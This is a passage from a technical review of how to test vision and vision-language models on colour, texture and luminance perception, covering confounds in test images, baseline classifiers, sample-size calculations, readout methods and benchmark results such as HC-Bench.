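| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 3.0 | 31.4 | 57.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 3.2 | 51.0 | 10.8 | 92.8 |

Twenty people with normal colour vision averaged 89% on a sample of ten full plates and 97% on ten clear ones. Most of the models could read the clear versions, so their failures on the full plates came mainly from not separating the figure from the background. The yes-or-no scores for right and wrong numbers have to be considered together, because Qwen2-VL 72B accepted the right number 96.6% of the time but also accepted nearly every wrong one.

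Results on somewhat newer models are similar. *HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in May 2025 on plates with two characters. GPT-4.1 read 33.6% of the two-digit numbers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.4%, while people read 99.4%. A ResNet-50 that the team trained on 2,000 plates reached 96.5%. The Decoder's *Researchers introduce ColorBench to test color understanding in vision language models* reports that 32 models often scored below 30% on colour-blindness tests and colour counting. All of these models are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

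Results differed on real Ishihara plates, which Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) used in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*. When asked to answer as someone with normal vision, GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates correctly, while five other models ranged from 0 to 71%. The real plates may be easier. They are also widely reproduced, so GPT-4o may have learned some of the answers in training.

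Ling and colleagues did not equalise brightness between the figure and the background, so these scores may not measure colour vision alone. They list the colours of their dots, and the sRGB formula gives the luminance of each. The averages below assume the colours within a group are equally common, as in the team's procedure.

| Colour set | Mean luminance of figure dots | Mean luminance of background dots |
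|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Only set 3 comes close to matching luminance between figure and background. In set 1, the single background colour has a luminance of 0.19, and both figure colours are brighter, at 0.26 and 0.28. A program that marked every dot above 0.22 would trace the number perfectly without using colour.

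The models tended to do best on set 1 and worst on set 3, as we would expect if they used brightness. Ling and colleagues attribute the pattern more generally to the larger contrast between figure and background. The evidence for brightness specifically is weak, because set 1 also has the fewest colours and therefore the clearest difference in hue. Set 5 has the largest difference in mean luminance, but the models did not do best on it. Even set 3 may contain a brightness cue, because the luminance of its figure dots varies more than that of its background dots (standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11).

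The plates in HueManity have a similar weakness. Grover and colleagues multiply each dot's colour by a random factor between 0.66 and 1.5, but they describe the characters as differing from the background in both colour and luminance. The factors come from the same range for figure and background, so they make the brightness of a single dot a less reliable cue but don't equalise the average brightness of the two regions. Shrinking 100 of the images from 900 to 300 pixels across raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34% to 49% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%. Shrinking averages neighbouring dots, which would expose a difference in mean colour as well as one in mean brightness, so these gains don't show that the models relied on luminance.

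Converting the plates to greyscale would separate these explanations. If a model still reads the number, it can do so from brightness alone. To test colour alone, the tester can follow Regan and colleagues by giving figure and background dots the same set of luminance levels in equal numbers. This removes luminance, as people see it, as a cue to the figure, but a reddish figure may still be visible in the red channel alone. A correct answer therefore wouldn't prove that the network compares colour channels.

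## Checking the images for leftover luminance cues

Images designed to test texture can still contain brightness differences, as the Ishihara-style plates for colour did. A tester should therefore audit an image set before running any model on it, using the values that enter the network, because resizing, cropping and colour conversion may all happen after the file is saved. The tester first looks for the faults that most often leave a luminance cue, then uses simple classifiers to look for others, and finally checks that the intended cues are still there.

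### How luminance cues survive

Even if exactly half of the elements in random noise are light, some patches have more light elements than dark ones by chance, so they are brighter than their surroundings (Ledgeway and Hutchinson, 2005, *The influence of spatial and temporal noise on the detection of first-order*).

Smith and Ledgeway (1997), in *Separate detection of moving luminance and contrast modulations*, found evidence that people use these clumps. People can tell which way a brightness pattern is drifting as soon as it is strong enough for them to tell its orientation. A contrast pattern usually has to be stronger for them to tell its direction than to tell its orientation. But this gap disappeared when the contrast pattern was made of unchanging noise with large elements, at least a fifteenth of a degree across, probably because the observers were following drifting patches of brightness.

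Other researchers disagreed about whether the clumps mattered. Benton and Johnston simulated a motion detector and found little sign of a consistent luminance artefact. They suggested that noise that changes from frame to frame makes direction harder to see, which would explain the gap without a separate mechanism for contrast. Gurnsey, Fleet and Potechin ran similar simulations and found detectable artefacts as the elements grew larger. Ledgeway and Hutchinson tested Benton and Johnston's explanation by adding changing noise to brightness patterns, and no gap appeared. For contrast patterns, the direction threshold was about 50% higher than the orientation threshold with both changing and unchanging noise. They tested only two people, one of them an author, but the results count against that explanation.

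Small elements make the clumps fainter, which may hide them from people but not from a network. In the earlier contrast border, pixels differ from the mean by 0.1 on the left and 0.3 on the right. If each element is one pixel, the average of an 8 by 8 patch has a standard deviation of 0.0125 on the left and 0.0375 on the right. With elements of 4 by 4 pixels, a patch holds only four, and these values rise to 0.05 and 0.15. In both cases the clumps are three times as strong on the right, and a network could in principle use that ratio even if the clumps are very faint. The tester can largely remove the clumps by putting equal numbers of light and dark elements in every small block, or by filtering the low spatial frequencies out of the noise before modulating its contrast.

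Reusing the same noise pattern creates a cue that even a linear filter can detect. If a pixel is always a light element, its value is 0.6 on the low-contrast side and 0.8 on the high-contrast side, so a classifier could classify the image from that pixel alone. In their 2019 experiments, DiMattina and Baker never showed an observer the same noise pattern twice and discarded patterns whose contrast was too uneven.

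A compressive curve turns a difference in contrast into a difference in mean, as happened with the contrast border when light was converted to stored values. Automatic brightness correction can do the same. Such a curve is steeper for dark values than for light ones, so this fault shows up as a high-contrast side that is always slightly darker, by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the contrast.

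Clipping has a similar effect when the mean is not in the middle of the range. Suppose both sides have a mean of 0.7, with pixels of 0.6 and 0.8 on the left and 0.3 and 1.1 on the right. The file can't store 1.1, so that value becomes 1.0 and the right mean falls to 0.65. The histogram then has a spike at 1.0.

Resizing can remove the texture or turn it into a luminance cue. If a program halves the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, a row alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 and a row alternating between 0.2 and 0.8 both become a uniform 0.5. The texture is gone, so a model's failure on this image isn't evidence that it can't use texture. If the program instead keeps every second pixel, the rows can become a uniform 0.4 and a uniform 0.2, which turns the contrast border into a luminance step. Larger elements survive resizing better but form stronger clumps, which is another reason to balance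 light and dark within small blocks. Testers of commercial models often can't inspect the resized image, so they need to leave a wide margin for these effects.

An abrupt change of contrast at a border can cut through a texture element and leave its light and dark halves unequal, so that they no longer cancel. To guard against this, DiMattina and Baker faded the contrast from one level to the other over a fifth of the image's width. They also faded the outer edge of the pattern into the background. But fading can also upset the balance between light and dark. Suppose every element has an amplitude of 0.2 before fading, and a region has two light elements at full strength near its centre and two dark ones at half strength near its edge. The numbers of light and dark elements are equal, but the region's mean is 0.05 above the background. The tester should therefore balance the means after fading.

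Regions can differ in brightness even when whole images have the same mean. If linen photographs are pale at the top and denim photographs are pale at the bottom, both can average 0.5. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* cites a suggestion by Vermaercke and Op de Beeck that rats relied partly on such a cue in a visual task, looking at the top middle of the screen and avoiding whichever picture was brighter there. To find these cues, the tester can divide each image into a grid, average the brightness of each cell over all the images in a class, and compare the classes cell by cell.

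Correcting one fault can introduce another. Scott-Samuel and Smith (2000), in *No local cancellation between directionally opposed first-order and second-order motion signals*, adapted a moving-dot experiment to work with dots defined by contrast as well. They made the dots larger and stopped them from overlapping, partly to keep out first-order information. In pilot tests, observers could then use the local density of the dots. They gave the same answers whether they were told to judge density or transparency, which was the intended subject of the experiment, so the team abandoned the design. The audit should therefore run on the final images, once all corrections are made.

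### Simple classifiers as baselines

A list of known faults won't cover every leftover cue, so the tester should also train classifiers that can use brightness but not texture, and test them on images not used in training. These classifiers should do no better than chance on texture-only images.

| Baseline | What it receives | Cues it can find | Cues it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel value | The average of each colour channel | One class is brighter or redder overall | Regions that differ while the image means agree |
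| Histogram | The number of pixels at each value | Clipping, or different shares of light and dark pixels | Where the light and dark pixels are |
| Blurred copy | For a 256 by 256 image, an 8 by 8 grid of averages | The layout of light and dark areas, including clumps | Differences finer than a grid cell |
| One linear filter layer | Filter outputs at every position, without rectification | Reused noise, and brightness differences that always have the same sign | Brightness differences whose sign varies |

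Logistic regression is a sufficient classifier for most of these inputs. The blurred copy also needs a small nonlinear classifier, because clumps can be light or dark. Photographs and noise patterns in the training set must not reappear in the test set, even in edited form.

A fabric with a stronger weave has a wider luminance histogram, so a classifier may succeed by using contrast that belongs to the texture. The tester has to check which part of the histogram differs before calling the difference a luminance cue.

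Linear baselines can also miss an obvious luminance cue. If the brighter side of a leaning border varies at random, the sign of a linear filter's output doesn't show which way the border leans. The baseline should average the luminance on each side, subtract one average from the other, and then take the absolute value, as in DiMattina and Baker's one-stage model. The absolute value should come last, because a baseline that applied fine-scale filters and took absolute values before averaging would be a filter-rectify-filter model and could detect texture. To check that the baselines work, the tester can add a known luminance step to some images and confirm that the baselines detect it.

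Baselines can change how researchers interpret a task. An influential study reported that rats recognised two computer-drawn objects at new sizes and angles, which seemed to require fairly advanced vision. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the 14 views of each object that the rats had learned. The classifier was right 89% of the time on the 40 new views, so a good score on this task was not evidence of advanced vision.

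A baseline that solves the task doesn't prove that the animal or model used the same cue. Vinken and Op de Beeck also compared the rats' performance on different views with predictions from the layers of a trained network. The first layer was enough to solve the task, but it explained only about 35 to 50% of the variation in performance between views, while later layers explained over 80%. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* adds that such comparisons had left out the rats' blurry eyesight and head movements. An audit for a network has a similar weakness if it uses the original files instead of the resized images the network receives.

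Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found a leftover cue in images they had designed themselves. The task was to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. To keep the two classes similar, they put a main outline in every image, closed in one class and open in the other, and surrounded it with shorter open lines. A ResNet-50 reached 99.95% accuracy, and people reached 88%. But BagNet-33, which works like BagNet-9 but with 33-by-33-pixel windows, came close to 90% without tracing the whole outline. It had apparently learned that a short line segment with a loose end meant an open outline. This cue worked because the segments of the surrounding lines were all nearly as long as its window or longer.

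They then tested both networks on images in which the surrounding lines often had shorter segments, which hid this cue. BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 probably didn't depend much on the cue. However, its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, so it wasn't recognising closed outlines in general. A tester who finds a leftover luminance cue can likewise remove it and check whether the model's accuracy falls along with the baseline's.

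### How many images the audit needs

Suppose the blurred-copy classifier gets 54% of 400 held-out images right on a task with two possible answers. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400), or about 0.025, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 49% to 59%. That interval includes both chance (50%) and 58%, so a tester who reports that the classifier was at chance has not ruled out a usable cue.

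If the true accuracy is 54%, a test with 400 images has only about a 36% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%. The number of images needed for an 80% chance is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / (0.54 − 0.5)]² ≈ 1,220

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. For a 90% chance of detection, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the tester needs about 1,640 images.

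Experiments on people often use far fewer trials. In one of their 2021 experiments, DiMattina and Baker ran 50 trials for each number of added dots, which gives an interval of about 12 points either side of 75%. This was enough to show that accuracy fell as they added dots, but an audit has to detect much smaller effects.

Generated images are easy to produce, so the tester can use 10,000 and narrow the confidence interval to about one percentage point either side. With photographs, the tester may have only 400. Saving three edited versions of each doesn't produce 1,200 independent trials, because versions of the same photograph share the same weave and lighting. The tester can still use every photograph as a test image once by rotating which ones are held out.

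The aim is to show that any leftover cue is small, so the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the interval includes 50%. The tester might decide in advance to accept an image set only if the upper end is below 52% for every baseline classifier. With 10,000 images, a score of 50.5% would pass and 51.5% would not. The result applies only to the baselines tested, since a better classifier might get more out of the same cue.

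### Positive controls

An image set can pass the audit because it contains no usable cue of any kind. To rule this out, the tester needs positive controls, which are tests that should succeed if the images and the procedure work.

One control is to train a filter-rectify-filter model on the texture-only images. DiMattina and Baker similarly fitted their 2019 model to the correct answers instead of people's responses, to see how an ideal observer would use the texture. If the model fails, resizing may have destroyed the texture, or the model may have fine filters of the wrong size or the wrong kind of rectifier. The filters in DiMattina and Baker's model, for example, respond equally to a pattern and its negative, so they can't distinguish light spots with dark rings from dark spots with light rings. Until some model of this type succeeds, a network's failure on the same images is not evidence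 that it ignores texture.

The network under test should also solve the luminance-only images. If it can't, it may be struggling with the task, the answer format or the artificial look of the images, which could also explain its failure on texture-only images. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) include a similar step in their tests of lightness illusions. They first train a decoder, a small add-on that reads a network's internal features, to report the lightness of plain grey shapes at the tip of an arrow, and then point the arrow at an illusion. If the decoder were inaccurate on the plain shapes, its errors on the illusion would mean little.

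The third control is to show both kinds of image to people, as Kim and colleagues did for REFINED-BIAS. People's success confirms that the cues are visible on a screen, but it doesn't prove that the texture-only images contain no luminance cues for them. DiMattina and Baker note that people detect darkening better and faster than equal brightening, so a high-contrast region might look slightly darker than its surroundings. Ledgeway and Hutchinson corrected their monitor using a light meter, then checked the correction with a sensitive motion task.

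If people fail on the texture-only images but the filter-rectify-filter model succeeds, the tester can still use the images to check whether a network uses that texture, but not to claim that the network lacks an ability people have. If people fail on the luminance-only images, the luminance step may be too faint or the instructions unclear, and the tester should fix this before comparing people with a network.

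Sometimes a baseline still beats chance after every correction, especially with photographs. The tester should then report the baseline's accuracy beside the model's. Success on those images no longer shows that the model uses texture, because brightness may have contributed. A failure can still be informative if the positive controls succeeded, since the leftover cue should have made the task easier.

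## Getting an answer out of the model

After auditing the images, the tester needs a readout, which is a procedure that turns the network's output or internal features into an answer to the test. A network trained to name objects, for example, has outputs such as "clock" and "truck", but none for "the left side is brighter" or "the border leans right".

A readout can miss a cue that the network represents. It can also do part of the task itself, so that the tester wrongly credits the network. The table lists the main risks for four common readouts.

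| Readout | How the tester gets an answer | Why it may miss a cue | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | Compares the network's features for two images | The distance measure ignores some changes | Changes that have nothing to do with the question |
| Linear probe | Trains a linear classifier on the frozen features | The features hold the cue in a form that a linear classifier can't use | Learning from the probe's own training images |
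| Trained task output | Trains the network, or a new final part, to do the task | Too little training, or unsuitable training images | Features that the original network didn't have |
| Verbal answer | Asks a vision-language model a question | The model misunderstands the question or can't describe what it detects | Guesses based on the wording of the question |

### Feature distance

To measure feature distance, the tester feeds two images into the network and calculates how far apart their internal features are. Cai and colleagues did this with their 45 encoders, which included versions of DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions. Their measure is

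S = (1/π) · arccos[F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)]

F_T and F_R are the features of the test and reference images, each written as one list of numbers. S is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, divided by 180 degrees. For example, if F_R = (1, 0) and F_T = (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and S is 0.25.

S depends only on the angle, so the distance between a set of features and the same features doubled is 0. If the features are the pixels themselves, a uniform image of 0.3 and a uniform image of 0.6 have a distance of 0. Between a uniform image and a patterned one, the tangent of the angle equals the pattern's RMS contrast. The angle between raw pixels therefore measures contrast but not overall brightness. A network's biases and nonlinear steps will usually make a brightness change alter the angle, but a tester who finds a small angle should also measure the straight-line distance.

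Cai and colleagues tried other distances and chose the angle because it agreed best with human data. That choice probably makes the encoders look a little more human than a measure fixed in advance would have.

Six of the nine tests measured contrast detection, for example by comparing a faint patch of stripes with a uniform field. Two measured masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The last measured contrast constancy, in which people see wide and narrow stripes as having the same contrast when the stripes are clearly visible.

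For detection and masking, the team took the faintest contrast people can see, multiplied it by ten factors between 0.5 and 2, and correlated the factors with S. A score near 1 means the distance grows steadily around the human threshold and is about the same at every point along that threshold. For constancy, the score is the average error in matching contrasts, so lower is better. The table shows six of the tests for one version each of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. It also includes ColorVideoVDP, a program built to imitate early human vision, and a baseline labelled "No Encoder", which appears to apply the distance to the images themselves.

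| Test | No encoder | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14 with registers) | OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32, LAION-2B) | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting grey stripes of different widths | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Detecting stripes at different luminances | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Detecting striped patches of different sizes | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Masking by stripes | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
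| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Contrast constancy (error) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The clearest human-like result was in masking, where both encoders scored well above the baseline. In contrast detection, human sensitivity peaks at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle. None of the encoders reproduced this curve, although some were less sensitive to very wide and very narrow stripes. All the plotted encoders lost sensitivity in dim images faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest this may come from training on sRGB photographs, which contain little information in their dark areas.

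DINOv2 and OpenCLIP showed partial constancy, but the baseline was nearly as close to the human data as the best encoder. If that baseline uses pixels, it comes this close because the angle between a striped image and a uniform one depends on the contrast of the stripes and not on their width. An encoder can get constancy by preserving this property, so the result is weak evidence that training produced the constancy.

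In a luminance test, the tester would compare each image with a copy that has no border but is otherwise identical, including the noise. If the noise differed between the two, the features would differ even if the border had no effect. A large distance between the two images' features shows that the border changed them, but not that the network could identify which way the border leans.

### Linear probes

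Cai and colleagues avoided training a classifier on the features because training one to compare contrasts introduces its own bias. A linear probe carries that risk, but it gives an answer that the tester can mark right or wrong.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes probes that separate an object from its background in 25 vision transformers. The team fed photographs with one main object into each frozen transformer, then trained a logistic regression on the features of each image patch:

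P(object) = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the patch's list of features, w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The team trained one probe per layer, kept the layer that did best on validation images, and ignored patches that straddled the object's outline.

They then tested the probes on held-out photographs in which they had filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. A probe should still work on these images if it relied on shape, but fail if it relied on the original surfaces. The table gives the share of patches classified correctly.

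| Model or rule | Original photographs | Refilled images | Refilled images, after training on such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L (best on refilled images) | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| CLIP-L | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.990 |
| FlexiViT-B (worst on refilled images) | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.964 |
| Rule using only the patch's location | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Rule using only each region's area | 0.924 | 0.944 | 0.944 |

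The best probe scored within 0.011 of one trained on refilled images, so it can't have depended much on the original textures. The area rule beat nine of the 25 models, which makes the high scores less impressive, although the rule had the advantage of knowing the true regions. Area doesn't explain the result for the best model, BEiT-3-L. On random shapes whose sizes the team controlled, it stayed at 0.986 while the area rule fell to 0.660.

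The team does not report matching the brightness of the fills. They included versions with the two fills swapped, so a probe that always chose the brighter region would get one version right and the other wrong. But swapping the fills can leave a luminance step along the outline, just as reversing the brighter side does with a leaning border. When the fills are plain colours, only a difference in colour or brightness marks the outline. The study therefore shows that many probes tolerate new textures and a reversal of brightness, but it does not show that they could find an object as bright as its background. Testing that requires fills with the same mean in every colour channel.

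A probe's result also depends on the images used to train it. When a curved border divided the image, the BEiT-3-L probe trained on photographs labelled the convex side as the object for 73% of patches, while a probe trained on the curved borders did so for 97.7%. The features therefore contain information about convexity that the probe trained on photographs made only limited use of.

A tester can use the same comparison for luminance. One probe is trained on borders that differ in both luminance and texture, another on borders that differ only in texture, and both are tested on new texture-only borders. If only the second succeeds, the features contain the texture difference, but the first probe relied on luminance. Probes can also learn such shortcuts from photographs. Probes on early layers did fairly well on the original photographs but were near chance on the controlled images, so they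 had probably learned features that tend to accompany objects.

The team also trained probes on networks with random weights, and these did much worse than probes on the trained networks. A luminance test needs this control because even random filters followed by a ReLU may respond differently to two textures.

The tester should also check whether a linear probe can express the answer. If the brighter side of a leaning border varies at random, a linear probe can't get the direction from signed brightness differences, just as the linear baselines couldn't in the audit. A small nonlinear probe could, but then the probe might be doing the comparison instead of the model.

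### An output trained for the task

Training the network on a related task, such as estimating reflectance (the share of light that a surface reflects), gives it an output that the tester can use directly. A cloth that reflects 80% of the light and lies in a shadow at a quarter of full illumination has the same luminance, 0.2, as a cloth that reflects 20% and lies in full light. Their pixels are equal, but the right answers are 0.8 and 0.2, so a network can get both right only by using the surroundings.

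Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2024), in *Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes*, trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on this task using scenes rendered in the graphics program Blender, which supplied the true reflectance of every surface. They then showed the networks lightness illusions, in which people see identical grey patches as different shades. A network that copied pixel values would give the patches equal reflectances.

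All the networks predicted illusions in most of the images, and the predicted illusions were stronger than in control images. They typically failed on two types, the argyle illusion and assimilation, in which a patch looks more like its neighbours. Their outputs depended strongly on pixels in shadowed areas, which fits the idea that they had learned to allow for shadows.

These networks were trained to estimate reflectance from the start, so their success shows what the architectures can learn but not what an ordinary object classifier represents. A follow-up, *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness* (Patel, Murray and colleagues, 2025), started with encoders trained on ImageNet or on depth prediction. The researchers trained a decoder to produce the reflectance image and either froze the encoder or trained it further. The frozen versions were only slightly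 less accurate, so the earlier training had already produced most of the necessary features, though the decoder may still have contributed a good deal.

The new models' responses matched human perception, but for the argyle and assimilation illusions they were no weaker in the control images, so the feature that is supposed to cause each of those illusions may not have caused the models' responses. Smaller models did as well as larger ones on the illusions despite estimating reflectance less accurately. Both studies are conference abstracts without effect sizes, so it is unclear how strong any of the illusions were.

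A model can respond to an illusion without estimating the lighting. In simultaneous contrast, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark surround than on a light one. If the patch is 0.5 and the surrounds are 0.2 and 0.8, a linear filter that subtracts the surround from the patch outputs 0.3 and −0.3, which matches the illusion. The same filter predicts the opposite of assimilation, in which a patch looks more like its surround. A tester who uses illusions therefore needs several types, each with a control image. Even then, the results only show whether the output follows the pixel value or its context, not whether the network can use texture.

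Training can also hide the fault the tester is looking for. If the fabric company retrained its brightness-averaging classifier on texture-only images, the new version might learn to recognise the weaves, but the version already in use would still rely on brightness.

### Answers in words

A vision-language model can answer the tester's question directly. For *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) built LAS&T, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for questions of this kind. The model sees a texture in one panel and has to choose which of three other panels shows the same texture. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

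In the hardest flat-image version, each panel had a different shape and a different background. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%, and people 98%. On rendered three-dimensional objects with different lighting, GPT-4o reached 91% and people 93%. People find the flat task easier, so Eppel and colleagues suggest that the models do relatively badly on it because they saw fewer abstract images in training. In some errors, the models mixed background features into their descriptions of the texture. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

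A luminance test could keep this format but give every texture the same mean in each colour channel, so a model couldn't match the panels by average colour or brightness.

The same dataset shows how much the readout can change a result. Eppel and colleagues also tested CLIP, whose features they could inspect. When they chose the panel with the most similar features, CLIP matched 36% of the textures in the hardest flat version, barely above chance. After they trained a network to extract texture information from the same features, it matched 78%. For DINOv2, the figures were 28% and 51%. Similarity across all the features reflected shape and background as well as texture, so a tester who used only feature distance would have concluded that CLIP's features contain almost no information about texture.

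Words may also limit what a model can report. In a similar test with shapes, Eppel and colleagues had a model describe each panel separately, then gave only the descriptions to a second model, which chose the match. When both the texture and the rotation varied, GPT-4o scored 77% this way and 79% with the image. They take this as evidence that the model's internal representation of a shape holds little more than its description does, but the scores don't establish that, because similar accuracy can come from different information. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 58% with the image to 68% with descriptions, so part of its difficulty with the image may have been comparing the panels rather than seeing them.

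### Hidden shapes made of light and dark areas

HC-Bench, introduced in *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), tests coarse luminance more directly. Its 112 pictures, made with an image generator, show scenes such as streets and lakes with words or objects hidden in them. The light and dark areas of each scene form the hidden word or object, which people can see by squinting or stepping back.

When asked what each image contained and whether anything was hidden in it, 11 vision-language models had accuracies between 0 and 5.36%. Naming the hidden content in the question raised accuracy to at most 10.71%. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels let the models identify 91 to 100% of the hidden words and objects. Changing the brightness or contrast hardly helped. In a trial with one image, five models and four such adjustments, only one of the 20 combinations worked.

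Shrinking the image helps because it reduces fine variation while keeping coarse differences in brightness, just as averaging over 100 dots would reveal a figure brighter than its background. Going from 512 to 64 pixels across averages blocks of 64 pixels, which would cut the variation to an eighth if the pixels varied independently. In real scenes, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the variation falls less.

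Later studies confirm the failure on the original images, but several found a much smaller benefit from shrinking. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, ran HC-Bench on recent models, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Original image | One eighth of the width and height | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 33.9 | 19.6 |
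| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 |

*ControlTrace* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 84 of the images. In *Now You See the Hate* (2026), shrinking the images to 64 pixels even lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B from 17.0% to 2.7%. Using seven differently processed views raised accuracy to 98.2%, but according to *ControlTrace*, this figure counts a success whenever the model answered correctly on any one view.

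Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues had people check the answers and accepted a general category for objects, while *ControlTrace* used automatic matching. The image sizes also differ. Shrinking HC-Bench's images from 512 to 1,440 pixels down to one eighth gives 64 to 180 pixels, which is partly outside the range that worked best for Li and colleagues, but 40 pixels is well inside it. So the near-total success of shrinking has not held up as a general result.

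Commercial services also resize images differently for different models. According to *Know When to Zoom* (2026), newer Claude models shrink large images to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side, and Gemini converts any image into a limited number of tokens, the units the model reads. The tester should record each model's limits and repeat the test at several sizes.

### Failure to see and failure to answer

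When a model outputs "no hidden word" for an image that contains one, the vision encoder may have lost the word, or the encoder may have kept it but the language model failed to output it. The tester can narrow down the cause by checking the answer format, the instructions and the internal features separately.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) checked the first two. Each of its 300 images contained two phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read 80 to 99.7% of the outlined phrases at 512 by 512 pixels, but at most 1% of the shaded ones. Ten people read 96.3% of the shaded phrases. At 64 by 64 pixels the outlines disappeared, and the models read 93.7 to 100% of the shaded phrases.

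The small images show that the models could recognise the letters and answer in the right format. One version of the prompt explained where both phrases were and told the models to ignore the outlines, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the failure either. With that prompt, some models gave a second phrase more often, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. İncidelen and colleagues found a few correct letters in some answers and take them as a partial signal. But the two phrases always had the same length and number of words, so a guess could match some letters by chance. Comparing each answer with the shaded phrase from a different image would show how many letters match by chance.

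Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B and measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The probes detected the presence of hidden text with an AUC between 0.956 and 0.981, but the best AUC for identifying which of ten Chinese characters was present was only 0.718. The encoder therefore represented the characters' identities weakly, at least in a form that these probes could use.

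The high score for text presence may reflect a difference in luminance. The team made the text-free images with an all-black control pattern and the others with a pattern containing the text. If the pattern controls light and dark, the two sets may differ in average brightness, which a probe on averaged features could detect. Running the mean-pixel baseline on the same pairs would show whether average brightness alone can distinguish the two sets.

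Part of the problem was how the probe combined the features. At one layer, averaging only the patches the strokes covered gave an AUC of 0.774, while averaging the same number of random patches from the text area gave 0.684. A probe that averages the whole image could similarly miss a texture difference confined to a small region.

Peng and colleagues also tested the whole model on 1,076 images from a content-moderation system and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its transcription matched the hidden text. People scored 98.6 and the model 26.5. Adding a copy of each image at one eighth of the size raised the model's score to 59.0 without any retraining. The small copy contains nothing that the original lacks, so the model had been failing to use information already in its input.

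Shrinking the images also reduces the number of tokens, which could itself have helped. To separate the two effects, the team blurred the images without changing the number of tokens, and the score rose from 26.4 to 39.3. With images fixed at 64 tokens, stronger blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. Fine detail therefore interferes with reading the coarse pattern, although the number of tokens may also matter.

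After special training, the model scored 88.6 on the original images alone. That training also changed the vision encoder, so the score doesn't prove that the original encoder represented the text well enough for the model to read it.

### Accuracy curves and thresholds

A single accuracy figure depends on how strong the tester made the cue. Plotting accuracy against cue strength avoids this problem and gives a threshold, the strength at which accuracy reaches a chosen level such as 75%.

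In the leaning-border task, the tester first varies the luminance step and leaves out the texture difference. Then the tester removes the step and varies the share of vertical bars on the two sides. Subtracting one share from the other gives the texture difference, which is 1 when one side has only vertical bars and the other only horizontal ones. Suppose a network gives these results:

| Luminance difference | Correct answers | Texture difference | Correct answers |
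|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 73% | 0.50 | 77% |
| 0.04 | 88% | 0.75 | 87% |
| 0.08 | 99% | 1.00 | 93% |

The tester plots each cue separately, with its strength on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and fits a smooth curve. DiMattina and Baker's model of border judgements supplies a suitable one, with an added term for lapses:

P(d) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) · Φ[(g·d)^p]

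Here d is the strength of the cue, and Φ, g and p are the same as in that model. The lapse rate ℓ is the share of images on which the vision model guesses regardless of cue strength. When ℓ is 0, accuracy reaches 75% at d = 0.674^(1/p)/g. With p = 1, g = 30 fits the luminance results and g = 1.5 fits the texture results, so the 75% thresholds are about 0.022 and 0.45.

The two thresholds are in different units, so the smaller number doesn't mean that the network is more sensitive to luminance. Comparing each threshold with people's threshold on the same images avoids this problem. If people's thresholds were 0.03 for luminance and 0.20 for texture, the network would need about three quarters of the luminance difference that people need, but more than twice the texture difference.

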